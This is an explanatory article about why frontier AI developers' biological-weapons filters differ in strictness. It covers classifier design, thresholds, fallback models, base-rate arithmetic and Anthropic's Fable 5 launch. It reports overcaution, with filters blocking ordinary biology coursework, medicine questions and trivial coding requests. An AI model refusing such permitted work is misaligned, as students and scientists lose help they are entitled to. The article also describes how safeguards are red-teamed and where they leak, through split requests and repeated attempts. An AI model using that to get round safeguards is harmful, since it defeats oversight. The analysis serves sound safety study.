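# Why AI developers' biological-weapons filters differ in strictness

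## What a biological-weapons filter does and what makes one stricter than another

A biological-weapons filter is an automated safeguard that keeps a general-purpose AI model from helping someone make or spread a dangerous pathogen or toxin. The companies that build the most capable models, known as frontier developers, run some form of this filter: Anthropic for Claude, OpenAI for ChatGPT, Google for Gemini, xAI for Grok and Meta for its assistant. The Frontier Model Forum's *Preliminary Taxonomy of AI Bio Misuse Mitigations* (2025), an industry document, describes the threat these developers have in mind as a malicious person using legitimate access to an AI system to create a biological weapon.

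Almost everyone who asks a chatbot about biology is a student, a patient, a doctor or a scientist, and a filter that stops the rare attacker also stops some of these users. Developers have settled on very different levels of strictness. Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues (2026), whose *BioTIER* is a set of test questions from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, describe some models that freely provide high-risk information and others that refuse benign science.

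The core of a filter is a classifier, an automated system separate from the main model that scores a request or an answer for prohibited content. The classifier is one of several layers, and much confusion about strictness comes from mixing them up.

### One question on its way through the system

Suppose a pharmacology student asks a chatbot why some snake venoms make blood pressure collapse, and how chemists got a medicine out of that. (The medicine is captopril, a treatment for hypertension.)

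Before the model writes anything, a classifier scores the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic does this without doubling its computing bill. A fast classifier screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to a slower, more accurate one. In one version, about 10% of traffic went on to the slower stage. Because the first stage never refuses a question itself, it can raise many false alarms without users noticing. In the final version, the first stage is a linear probe, a small formula applied to numbers the main model has already computed while processing the text, so it adds almost no computation.

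If the question passes, it goes to the main model, where the safeguard is the model's training. OpenAI's *Preparing for future AI capabilities in biology* (2025) describes two trained behaviours. The model refuses requests that are explicitly harmful or would enable a bioweapon. For dual-use requests, which can serve beneficial or harmful ends (virology experiments or genetic engineering, for example), it gives high-level insight but leaves out step-by-step instructions and laboratory troubleshooting. A trained refusal can therefore be partial, and the student might get a good general account of the venom without learning that the model could have said more.

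Developers add classifiers because current training methods do not make refusals robust enough on their own, according to the Google DeepMind paper *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026).

The classifier keeps scoring while the model writes its reply. In Anthropic's design, it scores the reply in small batches, each time together with the original question, because text that looks harmless alone may be harmful as an answer to that question. A high score stops the reply partway. For accounts that have drawn suspicion, OpenAI can instead withhold the whole reply while it runs additional checks, and the user sees no text if the reply fails them, according to *Safety checks*, OpenAI's guide for programmers.

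The last layer works after the conversation. When OpenAI blocks a reply, it also runs an automated review, with human reviewers where needed. Misuse can lead to a suspended account or, in egregious cases, a report to law enforcement. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes much the same arrangement for a hypothetical developer and adds identity checks at sign-up, which make it harder for a banned person to open another account.

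### A classifier block and a trained refusal look the same

If any of this goes wrong, the student sees only that no answer came. Programmers can sometimes see more. Anthropic's *Handle streaming refusals* explains that when a classifier intervenes, the reply includes a machine-readable stop reason and usually a policy category, whereas a refusal by the model itself arrives as ordinary text. The difference matters for lifting the block, because a developer can loosen a classifier by rewriting its rules or adjusting a threshold, without changing the main model. A trained refusal is part of the model, so changing it generally requires more training.

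Studies often count filter blocks and the model's own refusals together. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) tested an Anthropic model released in June 2026 on medical exam questions. The study counted a reply as a refusal if the reply carried a refusal stop reason or matched a list of refusal phrases. On one specialist exam, 305 of 2,450 replies counted as refusals. Of these, 266 contained no text, which suggests that the question was blocked before the model began to answer, and 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning that the system then withheld. Two earlier Claude models refused at most 0.4% of questions on the study's text-only exams. The abstract attributes the problem to the model's "willingness to engage", but judging from the study's logs, the model often seems to have been willing to answer and to have been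 stopped by something else.

Mahato (2026), in *Safeguard-Conditioned Uplift*, shows how far this error can mislead. He placed filters of his own behind commercial models and measured selectivity: the share of dual-use questions blocked, minus the share of harmless questions on matching topics blocked. Let P be 1 if the model's provider has already refused a request, and D be 1 if the added filter blocks a request that reaches it. The final outcome is then

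I = P + (1 − P) × D

and the added filter deserves credit only for the part that contains D. Two of his six combinations of model and filter passed his test for selective blocking. Both ran on the same Claude Opus model, whose provider refusals alone gave a selectivity of 55.3 percentage points. The added filters changed that figure by −4.3 points and by zero. A reader of the final refusal rates would have credited two filters that contributed nothing.

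The formula also implies that if the provider already refuses a third of harmless questions, no later setting can bring the total refused below a third.

### Why harmless and harmful requests resemble each other

Scientists developed captopril by isolating the toxic components of snake venom that make human blood pressure crash, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). The useful step in this work is also the dangerous one, so a request for help with it is a request for help isolating a toxin that can incapacitate people. Live vaccines are an even clearer example, because their makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against.

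A better classifier would not fully solve this. If a vaccine researcher and an attacker type the same sentence, a system that has only that sentence must treat them alike. At best, it can estimate the fraction, p, of people sending such a sentence who mean harm. For nearly every biology question, p is tiny but not zero, especially since a capable attacker will make a dangerous task look like ordinary research.

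### The four settings

A filter's strictness is how much content it stops. Four settings determine it: the scope, a written definition of what the classifier should catch; the threshold, the score above which the system acts; the response, what the system then does; and the exemptions for particular users.

A filter's scope gets the least public attention and may matter most. Marshall and colleagues give an example of a scope with three tiers, containing 542 test questions in total. The narrowest tier has 249 questions on topics with catastrophic potential, such as obtaining live high-risk pathogens, and they want models to refuse these to all general users. Another 149 questions cover dual-use research, including general methods for engineering viruses and for measuring how much of a pathogen a sample contains. They want only verified scientists to get answers to these. The remaining 144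 questions cover ordinary biology, some of it deliberately close to the restricted topics, and they want models to answer them all.

Suppose two filters have the same score threshold, 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1, and each applies its own rules perfectly. The narrow filter covers only the catastrophic tier, while the broad filter also covers the dual-use tier. A graduate student asks how to measure the concentration of a virus in a sample, a routine job in vaccine work. The narrow filter might score this question 0.02 and allow it, while the broad filter might score it 0.97 and block it. Over the whole test set, the narrow filter blocks 249 questions and the broad filter blocks 398. In real traffic, the ratio of broad-filter blocks to narrow-filter blocks would almost certainly be far larger, because people ask about routine virology much more often than about topics in the catastrophic tier.

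Neither filter has made a mistake here. A false positive is content outside the classifier's scope that it blocks, and a false negative is content inside the scope that it lets through. The graduate student's question is inside the broad filter's scope, so blocking it is correct by that filter's definition. A developer can therefore report very few false positives and still block most of virology. Changing a classifier's scope can greatly change how much it blocks. When Anthropic rewrote the scope of one biology classifier in August 2026 and retrained it, biology-related blocks fell by about 85% in the company's own tests, partly because the classifier stopped blocking some of the very probably harmless content that it had deliberately blocked as a safety margin.

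Developers and researchers choose the score threshold in several ways. Cunningham and colleagues set the thresholds for some of their classifiers to flag 0.1% of a public collection of chatbot conversations. Kramár and colleagues, whose paper is about cyberattacks rather than biology, minimised a weighted sum of the false-positive and false-negative rates, giving the most weight to false alarms on harmless traffic. They also tried using two thresholds. Requests below the lower one pass, the system acts on those above the upper one, and a larger language model decides the rest. Mahato capped the share of legitimate questions that a system may interfere with at 20%, allowed for statistical error, and chose the lowest threshold that respected the cap. If no threshold did, his procedure returned "infeasible".

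Published flag rates are usually a share of all traffic, and most conversations have nothing to do with chemistry or biology. Cunningham and colleagues report a rate of 0.05% for their final system, which they ran silently on real conversations, against 0.38% for its predecessor. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the paper on the predecessor, also reports a test on chemistry questions alone, where the classifiers blocked a further 3.4% of queries that the model itself had not refused. A chemist would therefore find that filter stricter than an average user would.

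The response setting determines how a flag affects the person who triggers it. At the mild end, OpenAI shows some users a notice that a request needs additional safety checks and offers a retry with a faster, less capable model. On Fable 5, Anthropic uses fallback, which sends the flagged request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A plain refusal gives the user no answer, and Anthropic says programmers must then reset the conversation before going on, which in effect ends or rewinds the chat. At the severe end, OpenAI warns organisations whose GPT-5 requests repeatedly score high and cuts off their access if the requests continue, usually after seven days.

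The same classifier can produce different responses in different products. Okonkwo and colleagues expected flagged questions to go to an older Claude model, but the system still reported Fable 5 in all 1,945 refusals they logged. The likely reason is that their program did not include this fallback. Anthropic explains that customers using its programming interface have to set it up themselves, and a program without it receives only the refusal.

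Exemptions rely on information about who sent a request, which the text alone cannot provide. Under trusted access, a developer checks a user's identity, institution and purpose and then loosens the filter for that user. The wording of the request is the same, but p now depends on a much smaller and better-known group of possible senders.

### Rare harm and the arithmetic of false alarms

Harmful requests are rare, and the consequences of this are hard to intuit. In an invented example, 100 of 10 million biology conversations are harmful. Filter A catches 80% of the harmful conversations and wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. Filter B catches 95% and wrongly flags 5%.

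| | Filter A | Filter B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Harmful conversations caught | 80 | 95 |
| Harmful conversations missed | 20 | 5 |
| Harmless conversations blocked | about 10,000 | about 500,000 |
| Harmful share of all blocks | about 1 in 126 | about 1 in 5,300 |

Filter A correctly allows 99.9% of harmless conversations, yet more than 99% of the conversations it blocks are harmless. This is because the base rate, the proportion of harmful conversations in the traffic, is only 1 in 100,000 here. The base rate also determines whether human review is practical. About one in 126 conversations blocked by Filter A is harmful, a ratio a modest review team could manage, compared with one in 5,300 for Filter B.

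Moving from A to B catches 15 more harmful conversations and blocks about 490,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 32,700 harmless conversations blocked for each additional harmful one caught.

A better classifier can catch more dangerous requests while blocking fewer harmless ones, and much of the research effort goes into that. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* claims a similar gain in the trained behaviour of the company's September 2026 model, which it says handles unsafe requests more safely than its predecessor and refuses fewer harmless ones. With any given classifier, though, the developer still has to decide how many harmless requests to block in order to catch more dangerous ones.

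### When blocking is worth it

Is one extra catch worth 32,700 wrong blocks? The answer needs two more quantities. Let c be the cost of wrongly blocking a harmless request, and L the expected loss from letting a harmful one through. For a request with probability p of being harmful, the expected cost of blocking is (1 − p) × c and the expected cost of answering is p × L. Blocking is cheaper when

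p × L > (1 − p) × c

which rearranges to

p > c / (c + L).

L is the chance that one answered request leads to a disaster, multiplied by the damage. Suppose c is one dollar, again an invented figure, and the damage is a trillion dollars. A developer that thinks the chance is 1 in 100 million gets an L of $10,000, while one that thinks it is 1 in a million gets $1 million. Nobody has data that could settle a disagreement of that size, although trials of whether models help novices in the laboratory provide some relevant evidence.

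The developer with the lower estimate of L should block any request whose probability of harm exceeds about 1 in 10,000. Even that threshold is severe, since it blocks some requests that are almost 99.99% likely to be harmless. The developer with the higher estimate should set the threshold at about 1 in a million. Their estimates of L differ by a factor of 100, so their thresholds differ by nearly as much.

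With the lower estimate, wrong blocks and misses together cost $210,000 for Filter A and $550,000 for Filter B. With the higher estimate, Filter A costs about $20 million and Filter B $5.5 million. Filter B becomes the better choice when L exceeds 32,700 times c. Above about 1.9 million times c, blocking every biology conversation costs less than using either filter. The same rule can therefore justify a total block on biology if L is high enough and the classifier is no better than Filter B.

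The threshold also depends on c. Falling back to a weaker model lowers c, because a user who gets that model's answer loses less than one who gets nothing. A lower c justifies blocking at a lower p, so a filter with a fallback can reasonably block more requests, and counting blocks alone will make it look harsher than it is for users.

The base rate also explains why someone might weight false positives more heavily than misses, as Kramár and colleagues do, without caring more about annoyed users than about attacks. Their weights apply to rates, and the false-positive rate covers far more conversations than the miss rate. In the invented traffic above, one percentage point of false positives affects about 100,000 people, while one percentage point of misses is a single conversation. The false-positive rate therefore deserves the heavier weight whenever L is less than about 100,000 times c.

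In their safety policies, developers approach L through what a model can do. The policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of dangerous ability that require stronger safeguards. A model reaches OpenAI's "High" threshold for biology if it could give meaningful help to novices with basic relevant training in creating a biological or chemical threat. OpenAI commits to not releasing such a model until it is confident that it has sufficiently mitigated the risks. Anthropic has one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds and a higher one for helping experts pursue novel weapons. Marshall and colleagues report that Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4.8 the safeguards for the lower threshold and judged that the model did not reach the higher one. They also report that Google put safeguards on Gemini 3.1 Pro as a precaution, although it had placed the model below Google's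 critical level.

When filters depend on a capability threshold, two models of almost equal ability can get very different filters if they fall on opposite sides of it. A developer that cannot tell whether a model has crossed the threshold has to decide whether to act as if it had.

### What the rule leaves out

The rule treats each request as a single event, but attackers can try again. If attempts are independent, which is a simplification, an attacker who tries five times has a 67% chance of getting at least one answer through Filter A and a 23% chance with Filter B. After twenty tries, the chances are 99% and 64%. Banning accounts at the first catch would hold the chances at 20% and 5% per account, but it would also ban the people behind 10,000 harmless conversations under Filter A, or 500,000 under Filter B. That is a strong reason to ban only after repeated flags and to spend effort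 on reviewing the flags.

Clymer and colleagues account for repeated attempts by measuring how long they take. Hired testers try to get a fixed set of harmful requests answered, and the developer plots the number of answers they obtain against the hours they spend. The developer adds hours for each ban a tester would have received, then compares the curve with an estimate of how long a novice with less than $30,000 would persist. On this view, a filter that everyone can eventually beat may still be worth having if beating it takes more time than an attacker would save by using the model.

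Requests that arrive in parts are also difficult to filter. Each part may have a p well below the threshold when the whole would not, and a rule applied to each message separately misses the combined risk. The developer then has to assess the account. OpenAI does a version of this. When its systems identify a high volume of recent requests from an account as potentially risky, it can temporarily apply additional checks to every request from that account, whatever the subject. A busy virologist's accumulated questions can therefore slow down her unrelated work.

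The loss L also depends on what other developers do. Clymer and colleagues measure a model's risk against a world in which it had not been released, so an answer that an attacker could easily get elsewhere adds little. SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* concludes that even the most robust safeguards offer little practical security if highly capable, permissive open-weights models (models that anyone can download and run) are freely available. Under the decision rule, a developer who believes this should lower L and loosen its filter.

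But if every developer reasons that way, each can use the others' leniency to justify its own. Marshall and colleagues argue for a shared minimum because, when models refuse different things, a person can gather from several of them what no single one would provide. A strict filter on one model then protects mainly against help that only that model can give, so L ought to be highest for the developer furthest ahead in biology.

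## Anthropic's filters on its Opus and Sonnet models

Anthropic first put a biological-weapons filter on a Claude model, Claude Opus 4, in May 2025, before it had decided whether the model was dangerous enough to need one. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) gives the reasoning. The company's safety policy had a capability threshold called CBRN-3 (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear). A model reaches it if it can "significantly assist individuals or groups with basic STEM backgrounds" in obtaining, producing or deploying such weapons. An undergraduate science degree counts as a basic background.

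Claude Sonnet 3.7, the company's previous best model, was well below that threshold. Opus 4 did clearly better on test tasks that stand in for weapons work, and some outside testers found it qualitatively different from any model they had tried. Anthropic could no longer rule out that Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and it was still testing the model when it released it.

AI Safety Level 3, or ASL-3, refers to a set of protections, not to how dangerous a model is. Some of them protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, from theft. The others guard against misuse, and the classifier is the central one. Claude Sonnet 4 had improved only modestly on the same tests, so Anthropic released it under the weaker ASL-2 standard. Two models of the same generation therefore had different filters. By the end of 2025, Sonnet 4.5 also had ASL-3 protections.

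Anthropic put the new protections on Opus 4 partly out of caution and partly to get practice at running them. It had decided after Sonnet 3.7 to use them on its next top model whether or not they proved necessary. It also kept the option of going back to ASL-2 if further tests showed that Opus 4 was below the threshold.

### How Anthropic builds a constitutional classifier

The filtering method comes from *Constitutional Classifiers*, a 2025 paper by Mrinank Sharma, Meg Tong and colleagues at Anthropic. It starts with a "constitution", a set of plain-English rules that define what the filter covers. For Opus 4, Anthropic sorted uses of the model into three groups: prohibited, clearly permissible, and those that could be permissible but are also relevant to weapons.

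Sharma and colleagues published an example for chemical weapons, in which the list of allowed content is far longer than the list of forbidden content. The allowed list includes the chemistry of cooking, common medicines and school laboratory work. It also includes harmful requests unrelated to chemistry, such as requests for help counterfeiting money. The classifier has to learn not to flag these because other safeguards deal with them.

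Next, the researchers have a language model write requests and answers for every category, using one that lacks the usual training to refuse harmful requests. They make more examples by translating and rephrasing these and adding known styles of attack. They then fine-tune, or further train, a language model on the collection until it can sort harmful examples from harmless ones. This method doesn't require real conversations about weapons, and when the rules change, the developer can generate new examples and retrain the model.

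The allowed list also helps the classifier catch attacks. Including it improved robustness by more than 40% in one of the paper's experiments because of how the researchers set thresholds. They first capped false positives. On a public collection of chatbot conversations, for example, the filter could add at most half a percentage point of false positives in multi-turn conversations. They then chose the thresholds that caught the most attacks within those caps. A classifier that flags cooking as weapons chemistry reaches the cap sooner, so it has to run at a less sensitive setting.

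Judging an answer is harder than judging a question because the classifier has only the part written so far. Sharma and colleagues trained their classifier to estimate, after every token (a word or piece of a word), whether the finished answer would be harmful. As training went on, they gave more weight to the highest score so far and less to the current one. This matches how the filter works in use, where one high score ends the answer.

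A single false spike can therefore cost a user the whole reply. In the 2026 successor, Cunningham and colleagues trained their probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that one odd word would matter less. When the probe finds an exchange suspicious, a separate classifier also scores it, and the system combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

Suppose the probe gives a harmless virology answer a score of 2, the classifier gives it −3, and a final score above zero counts as harmful. (The scores and the cut-off are invented.) The final score is (0.55 × 2) − (0.45 × 3) = −0.25, so the answer continues. The probe alone would have stopped it. Scientists stand to gain the most from adding the classifier, since Cunningham and colleagues found that the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests than the separate classifiers did.

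### What the published refusal rates measure

Anthropic's published refusal rates range from about 44% to less than 0.04%, but they are for different filters. The table lists the main rates.

| Filter | Weapons covered | Traffic | Refusal rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2025 prototype | CBRN | Claude.ai | about 44% |
| 2025 improved version | CBRN | Claude.ai | about 1.74% |
| 2025 chemical version | Chemical only | 5,000 random Claude.ai conversations | 0.38 points more than without the filter |
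| 2026 production version | CBRN | Sonnet 4.5 traffic, December 2025 | 0.05% |

The prototype was an experiment in catching attacks while accepting almost any drawback, and its developers called its refusal rate impractically high. The 0.38% figure in the paper's abstract comes from a filter for chemical weapons, so it does not measure how a biology filter affects users. It is also based on only about 19 of 5,000 conversations. The chemical-weapons filter added 23.7% to the cost of running the model and cut the success rate of automated attacks from 86% to under 5%.

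Cunningham and colleagues' new filter refused 0.05% of production traffic, about a third less than the 0.073% refused by a filter of the older design covering the same range of weapons. They also compare their 0.05% with that 0.38%, which makes the fall look like almost 90%. Two intermediate designs refused even less than the final one, at 0.038% and 0.036%.

The clearer gain was in efficiency, as the final design needs about 3.5% of the extra computing that the older one needed. Hired testers also found serious weaknesses in it about a quarter as often per attempt, but the final design's rate is based on only one such weakness.

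Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, reported an 11-month gap in the filters' coverage of exchanges with contractors, which Anthropic had disclosed in its August 2026 risk report. The company can presumably identify contractors more easily than customers, but 133 million exchanges is still a lot to leave without the central safeguard.

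### The stated scope and what users met

*Understanding Sonnet 4.5's Safety Filters*, Anthropic's help page for customers, says the filters target extended, end-to-end weapons workflows. They are not meant to stop general scientific discussion, education or commonly available information. The classifiers on Opus 4 at first covered only biological weapons, whereas the Sonnet 4.5 guidance covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

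Aiming at whole workflows makes sense if building a weapon takes many steps and any of them can fail. Sharma and colleagues illustrate this with a simple model. Suppose a project has 50 steps, and a novice completes each with a probability of 95% given a fully detailed answer, or 50% given half the detail. With an unfiltered AI model, the chance of finishing is 0.95⁵⁰, or about 8%. Now suppose a filter lets full detail through 60% of the time and half the detail otherwise. Each step then succeeds with probability

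0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77

and the whole project with probability 0.77⁵⁰, about 2 in a million. A leaky filter could thus ruin a long project without blocking every isolated fact. The authors offer the model only as an illustration, and it probably flatters the filter. A real novice who fails at a step can ask again, and the steps are not independent.

In practice, the filters stop more than workflows. Anthropic acknowledged in 2025 that they often block single, easily found facts, such as the chemical formula of a nerve agent, even though that is not their purpose. For Sonnet 4.5, the company warns customers about three kinds of harmless content that can set the filters off:

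- strings that look like code or cipher, including Base64 text (a common way of encoding files), hexadecimal sequences and the hashes that label versions of a program
- long, complicated instructions with many conditions
- biology-related content in general

The first item probably results from how Anthropic trains its classifiers. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up coded communication, regardless of what the code conceals, and a version label looks like coded text. Computational biologists might have particular trouble because a DNA sequence, as a long string of letters, can also look like coded text, although the help pages do not mention sequences.

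The third item fits poorly with the promise to leave general science alone. Anthropic advises customers to rephrase requests to avoid biology if their products do not need it. That advice is reasonable for a shop's chatbot but does not help a biology teacher, who cannot avoid the subject.

Users blocked by Sonnet 4.5's filters could easily switch to another model. Anthropic's *Understanding Sonnet 4.5's API Safety Filters*, written for programmers, suggests detecting a block and automatically retrying with Sonnet 4, which Anthropic had released under ASL-2. Vetted researchers could also apply for exemptions.

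Anthropic would defend some blocks that fall outside the stated scope. *Anthropic Threat Report Exposes Attempts To Build Biological Weapons With Claude* (Leong, 2026) describes a request that the company's classifiers flagged in May 2026. A user with ties to a military research institute wanted help drafting a grant application for work that would make a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily. A grant application is hardly an end-to-end workflow, but a filter that ignored this one would have an important gap.

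### Complaints about Opus 4.7

In April 2026, users of the newly released Opus 4.7 began to complain that it blocked harmless requests. SC Media's *Anthropic's Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints*, summarising The Register's reporting, counts more than 30 complaints that month. Users blamed an updated classifier that enforces Anthropic's acceptable use policy, the general rules on what customers may do with Claude.

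Those rules cover much more than weapons, so the complaints are weaker evidence about the biology filter than they might seem. Some concerned structural biology, the study of the shapes of proteins and other large molecules. Others came from people teaching cybersecurity, where separate safeguards against misuse apply.

Other reported blocks involve neither field. In *Claude opus 4.7* (2026), a bug report on the forum of the programming tool Cursor, a user described being blocked for asking the model to change a setting from true to false, or to write "Hello, world!". The user listed the model as both Opus 4.5 and Opus 4.7, so the version is uncertain.

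Thirty complaints cannot establish a refusal rate, because nobody knows how many users were blocked and didn't complain, or how many requests went through. The complaints are good evidence that something went wrong for some users, but they do little to show that Anthropic had tightened its biology filter.

### How a low overall rate can hide a high rate among biologists

An overall rate of 0.05%, or one refusal in 2,000 requests, puts only a loose limit on how often biologists are refused. If r is the refusal rate over all traffic and s is the share of traffic that comes from professional biologists, then the rate among biologists could be as high as

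r / s

which happens when every refusal falls on a biologist. If biologists send 1% of requests, an overall rate of 0.05% allows a rate of up to 5% among them. If they send 0.2%, it allows 25%. These shares are invented, and the true rate among biologists would be lower to the extent that the filter also stops other people, such as programmers with their version labels.

The 2025 chemical filter flagged few ordinary conversations but many harmless questions about advanced chemistry. Sharma and colleagues tested it on two sets of harmless exam questions. It wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a broad set of school and university exams, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions written to be hard to answer with a web search. The second figure is nearly 70 times the 0.38% measured on ordinary conversations. Exam questions are not a sample of what chemists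 ask, and the rates could differ for a biology filter.

The chance of an extra block grows with repeated use. If each query independently carries the 3.4% risk of an extra block that the same filter showed on chemistry conversations, a chemist who sends 20 queries has about a 50% chance of getting at least one. In real work the blocks would cluster, with some chemists getting many and others none.

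Sharma and colleagues attribute the high GPQA rate to classifiers that cannot interpret difficult chemistry well enough. They cite as evidence that larger classifiers, held to the same level of robustness, generally made fewer such mistakes. If they are right, better classifiers should reduce this part of the problem, but not the part that comes from the scope.

### CB-1, CB-2 and the broader filter on Opus 5.5

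Anthropic now uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, CB-1 for help with making known weapons and CB-2 for help with making novel ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, released on 22 September, treats the model as having reached CB-1 but not CB-2. The model differed only modestly from Claude Mythos 5.1, a more restricted Anthropic model, and shared several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below CB-2. Anthropic judged that these weaknesses limit how far Opus 5.5 can replace scarce human experts.

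Opus 4.8 received the same two judgements earlier in the year. The earlier and later judgements may not be strictly comparable, because Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists an update to the threshold for novel weapons.

Anthropic changed the filter with Opus 5.5, which has the expanded biology safeguards built for Claude Fable 5. These safeguards cover far more ordinary research than the earlier Opus filters were meant to, so the two thresholds alone cannot explain how strict an Opus filter is. More likely, Anthropic also considers how capable a model is between the thresholds. Fable and Mythos are versions of the same underlying model, and once an Opus model performed about as well as they did in biology, a looser filter on it would have been hard to justify.

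In August, dual-use questions in virology, toxicology and molecular design from Fable 5 users still went to Opus 5, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Updates Claude Fable 5 Biology Safeguards*. Opus 5 was still the fallback in November, when Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) described the release of Fable 5.2. This is unsurprising, because the newer Opus 5.5 launched behind the same kind of filter and would have blocked many of the questions passed to it. A virologist without special access who asked Fable 5.2 such a question would therefore get an answer from the older Opus 5.

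## Claude Fable 5: a launch with almost all biology blocked

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released its most capable model in two forms. Claude Fable 5 was available to everyone, but its classifiers sent almost all biology questions, including ordinary ones, to Claude Opus 4.8, an older and weaker model. Claude Mythos 5 had the same weights but looser filters, and only vetted organisations could use it. The first were cybersecurity and infrastructure organisations, for whom Anthropic lifted the cybersecurity filter. Biologists had to wait for a separate access programme.

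### Why Anthropic widened the filter

Earlier Claude filters covered a narrow set of weapons-related questions. In its launch announcement, Anthropic doubted that this was still enough, because it was worried about well-resourced groups seeking help with very risky research and because its models had become better at real scientific tasks.

Anthropic's main public example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which gene therapies use to carry genes into cells. The models had to predict how a genetic change would affect the assembly of the virus's outer shell, using unpublished candidates from the company Dyno Therapeutics. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models, even though Anthropic had not explicitly trained them for the task. Anthropic notes that shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not show that the model could design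 a dangerous virus.

In the system card for the two models, Anthropic (2026) judged that Mythos 5 had not reached CB-2, the threshold for novel weapons, but said this was much less clear than for earlier models. Mythos 5 was weak at open-ended ideas and at recovering from critical errors. It could still speed up an expert team and improve the team's chances, and in a few areas it might already replace a world-class specialist. Going by the thresholds alone, Fable 5 needed only the kind of filter that Opus 4.8 had. Anthropic kept that narrower filter and added the broad one because the model was so close to CB-2.

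Anthropic made the filter so broad because it wanted to release Fable 5 quickly. In August, it said the alternative was to hold the model back for "weeks or months" while it worked on better safeguards. A classifier that detects any biology is presumably much easier to build than one that detects only dangerous biology.

I find no obvious loser in that choice at launch.

If Anthropic had waited, biologists would have spent those weeks using Opus 4.8, which answered their questions anyway, and everyone else would have gone without Fable 5. But this argument justifies a very broad filter only for as long as the delay would have lasted.

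Anthropic expected Fable 5's safeguards to trigger in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. That figure covers biology, chemistry, cybersecurity and attempts to copy the model. Like other rates over all traffic, it is a poor guide to how often biologists are affected. If nearly every biology question causes a fallback, the figure mainly implies that fewer than about 5% of sessions contain a biology question.

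### What users see when a request falls back

Anthropic's help page *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5* says that when a request sets off the classifiers, the app runs it again on an Opus model, tells the user that the model has switched, and labels the answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The conversation stays on Opus until the user switches back. Switching back may not last, because the original question is still in the conversation and can set off the classifiers again.

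The classifiers also check everything else the model reads, including files, web search results and Claude's memory of earlier chats. A user can therefore trigger a fallback without mentioning biology. Opus has its own filters, so it may block the request too. Users can turn off the automatic switch, in which case a block pauses the conversation.

Anthropic charges for biology requests that Fable 5 blocks before it starts to answer, but not for cybersecurity requests blocked at the same stage. It says the charge is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the safeguards, and that biology is among the categories with the lowest false-positive rates as of September 2026. That may be true, but virologists could still be blocked often, because their dual-use questions do not count as false positives when blocked.

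Falling back to Opus 4.8 makes sense if the danger lies in what the best model can add. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. A student asking about cell division loses very little by getting the Opus answer, but a protein designer could lose a great deal if Mythos 5 made parts of drug design about ten times faster for Anthropic's own experts, as the company claims.

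### A test with 120 exam questions

The most detailed public measurement of the launch filter's effect on schoolwork is a small self-published study, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*. It gave Fable 5 the first 15 questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a broad collection of exams that Anthropic's researchers had also used on their chemical filter. It sent each question in a fresh session, with an instruction to reply only with the letter of the right answer.

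| Subject | Questions Fable 5 blocked |
| --- | --- |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 |
| Virology | 11 of 15 |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 |
| High-school mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 |

Opus 4.8 answered all 120 questions under the same conditions, which suggests that Fable 5's classifiers caused the blocks. The blocked questions included one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how long the body takes to rebuild phosphocreatine, an energy store in muscle, after intense exercise.

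Fable 5 blocked 43 of the 120 questions overall, or 36%, but this rate depends on the choice of subjects. Half the questions came from subjects in which it blocked nothing. In the other four subjects, it blocked 43 of 60, or 72%.

The study also used only 15 questions per subject. If they were a random sample, the 15 out of 15 blocked in school biology would be compatible with a true block rate anywhere from about 78% to 100%, and the 11 out of 15 blocked in virology with a rate from about 45% to 92%. Even if the filter treated the two subjects identically, a gap this large would appear about one time in ten. The study's most striking finding, that the filter blocked school biology more often than virology, may therefore be due to chance.

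Nobody appears to have reviewed the study, and it used multiple-choice questions, which people rarely ask a chatbot. The study was also done before Anthropic's August update, and according to the study, the company can retune the classifier at any time. But the main result is hard to doubt, because Anthropic later said it had launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked.

The study ran its questions through Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, and each blocked question returned an error instead of an answer from Opus. In automated work, where one model hands tasks to others, a single error can stop the whole job. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* also mentions users whose sessions stopped partway through a task, and who therefore got no benefit from the fallback.

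### The August update and the safety margin

The launch filter was in use for less than two months in total. Anthropic took both models offline in June after the US government ordered it to suspend access for foreign nationals, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on 1 July, according to Anthropic's *Newsroom*. The company replaced the biology classifier in early August.

Anthropic rewrote the classifier's constitution to spell out exemptions for harmless uses and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful requests and dual-use research. In the company's tests, biology fallbacks fell by about 85% across its products. Most of the benefit went to healthcare professionals and people asking about symptoms, lab results and coursework.

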